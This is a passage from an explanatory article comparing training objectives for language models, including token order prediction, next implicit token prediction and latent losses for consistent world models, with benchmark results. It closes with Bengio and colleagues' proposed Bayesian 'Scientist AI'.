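Neither method changes the ideal next-token probabilities for a sufficiently flexible network, because each keeps the usual loss and the network can minimise it and the added loss at the same time. In practice, training produces an imperfect model, and the added loss affects which one. It could therefore improve or harm calibration, so its effect has to be measured.

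Zuhri and colleagues trained models of three sizes with each of four objectives, on up to 104 billion tokens, and compared them on nine benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy on eight of these, leaving out Lambada, which tests next-word prediction by having the model predict the last word of a passage.

| Objective | 340 million parameters | 1.8 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 36.2% | 44.0% | 49.3% |
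| Multi-token prediction | 36.2% | 44.6% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek's variant | 34.1% | 43.8% | 47.7% |
| Token order prediction | 37.0% | 46.0% | 50.7% |

Token order prediction did best at every model size, but the gains are small, and more than half of the gain at 7 billion parameters comes from one trivia test. The comparison also put multi-token prediction at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers gave those models three fewer shared layers to keep the number of parameters roughly equal during training. After further training on mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model with token order prediction scored higher than the ordinary model on school problems (55.6% against 53.5%) but lower on competition problems (20.4% against 21.7%).

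The difference was much larger on the path-finding puzzle. With five paths of length five, small models trained with token order prediction found the right path every time. Models trained with multi-token prediction, using four future tokens, scored 19.5%, about the same as guessing, though they solved the three easier versions perfectly.

None of these benchmarks tests calibration, agreement between answers or reasoning about the effects of interventions. The closest to a calibration measure is perplexity on Lambada, the exponential of the average log loss. At 7 billion parameters, it was 7.97 for next-token prediction, 7.64 for token order prediction and 8.99 for multi-token prediction (lower is better). Log loss is a proper score, but it also depends on how accurate the model is, so these figures don't show which model is best calibrated.

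### Predicting internal states

LeCun would prefer models to predict an abstract representation of what comes next instead of the thing itself. Next implicit token prediction adds a version of this to ordinary pretraining. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *NITP* that cross-entropy constrains a model's final internal state mainly in the directions that affect the next token's score. In other directions, the states can drift into a narrow range, which may limit what the model can represent.

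Their added loss compares the final state $h_t$, after a small network $\mathcal{P}$ has transformed it, with the internal state $z_{t+1}$ that the next token produces in an early layer:

$$L_{\text{NITP}} = 1 - \cos\big(\mathcal{P}(h_t),\, z_{t+1}\big)$$

The loss is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. An early layer is a useful target because it already reflects some context, so "bank" gives a different state in texts about rivers than in texts about money. Training holds the target fixed, so the model can't lower the loss by changing it.

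In a 9-billion-parameter model, the method raised the average score over 13 benchmarks from 40.3% to 42.9% and used about 2% more computation in training. The largest gain was on C3, a reading comprehension test, where the score rose from 56.7% to 63.0%. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 15.3% to 21.0%. Zhang and colleagues report that the loss on held-out text stayed the same, so the method didn't improve next-token probabilities on average.

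One of the benchmarks, Balanced COPA, involves choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an everyday event. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.7% in the largest model and from 61.2% to 62.9% in the smallest, but didn't change in the middle one. This is weak evidence about causal reasoning, because learned associations between events may be enough to answer such questions.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, April 2026) comes closest to testing consistency. It shows that multi-token prediction makes a model's internal states more similar for different histories that lead to the same future. This is desirable when two routes reach the same street corner, since the options from there are the same.

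Training a model to predict several steps ahead can also teach it moves that don't exist. In the simplest example, the training data contain only the routes A–C–E and B–D–E. Because C and D both lead to E, learning to predict two steps ahead also strengthens a link from A to D that never occurs in the data. On random graphs, in cases chosen to test for such shortcuts, a model gave illegal moves a probability of 0.5% when trained with next-token prediction and 1.5% when trained to predict four steps ahead.

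Zhong and colleagues therefore add a loss that ties each prediction to the true route. If $\hat{h}_{t,k}$ is the state from which the model predicts the token $k$ steps ahead, the loss is

$$L_{\text{latent}} = \sum_{k=2}^{K} \big\|\hat{h}_{t,k} - h_{t+k-1}\big\|^2,$$

where $h_{t+k-1}$ is the state the model reaches after reading the true steps in between. Another added loss keeps the predicted state close to the model's representation of the target token. The table shows results for models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan.

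| Measure | Next token only | Eight tokens | Eight tokens plus added losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes to the destination | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Valid routes despite random detours | 69.2% | 71.6% | 73.3% |
| Continuations shared by two routes to the same place | 10.8% | 11.4% | 14.3% |
| Distinctions between situations that match the map | 35.7% | 29.3% | 28.5% |

The third row measures a kind of consistency. If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, a model should also accept for one route the continuations it writes for the other. A true map would score 100%, so all three models are very inconsistent, although their routes are almost always valid. The detours in the second row are interventions, because the researchers forced turns that were not the model's top prediction. The added losses improved both measures, but the models became worse at distinguishing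 different situations. The researchers say they have not fully explored whether the method works for open-ended language.

### Estimating explanations instead of imitating text

All these methods still train a model to continue text as its writers did. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more radical change, a "Scientist AI" that would treat text and other data as observations to explain. One part would generate theories of how the data arose, and another would answer questions by averaging over those theories. Bengio and colleagues intend it as a safer alternative to AI agents, since it would estimate what is true without pursuing goals of its own.

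The ideal answer comes from Bayes' rule. With $T$ for a theory and $D$ for the data,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid D) = \sum_T P(\text{answer} \mid T)\,P(T \mid D), \qquad P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T).$$

The treatment records discussed earlier show what this would change. They fit two theories equally well. In one, the treatment helps, and 70% of patients would recover if everyone were treated. In the other, it harms, and 58% would recover. If the theories start out equally probable, they remain so given the records, and the answer is the average, 64%, with the disagreement still visible. If a randomised trial then finds that 70 of 100 treated patients recover and 50 of 100 untreated ones do, the result favours the first theory by about 400 to 1, and the answer moves close to 70%.

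Doing this calculation exactly would achieve much of what the other objectives aim for, because probabilities from a single distribution over theories are coherent and causal theories predict the effects of interventions. The results would still depend on the starting probabilities $P(T)$ whenever the data don't decide between theories. No computer can list every theory of the world, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate the calculation, for example with generative flow networks, which learn to sample theories in proportion to their probability. Like any other trained network, these can be miscalibrated or inconsistent. The 2025 paper is a research plan, with no trained Scientist AI and no measurements of how closely such a network would approximate the exact calculation.
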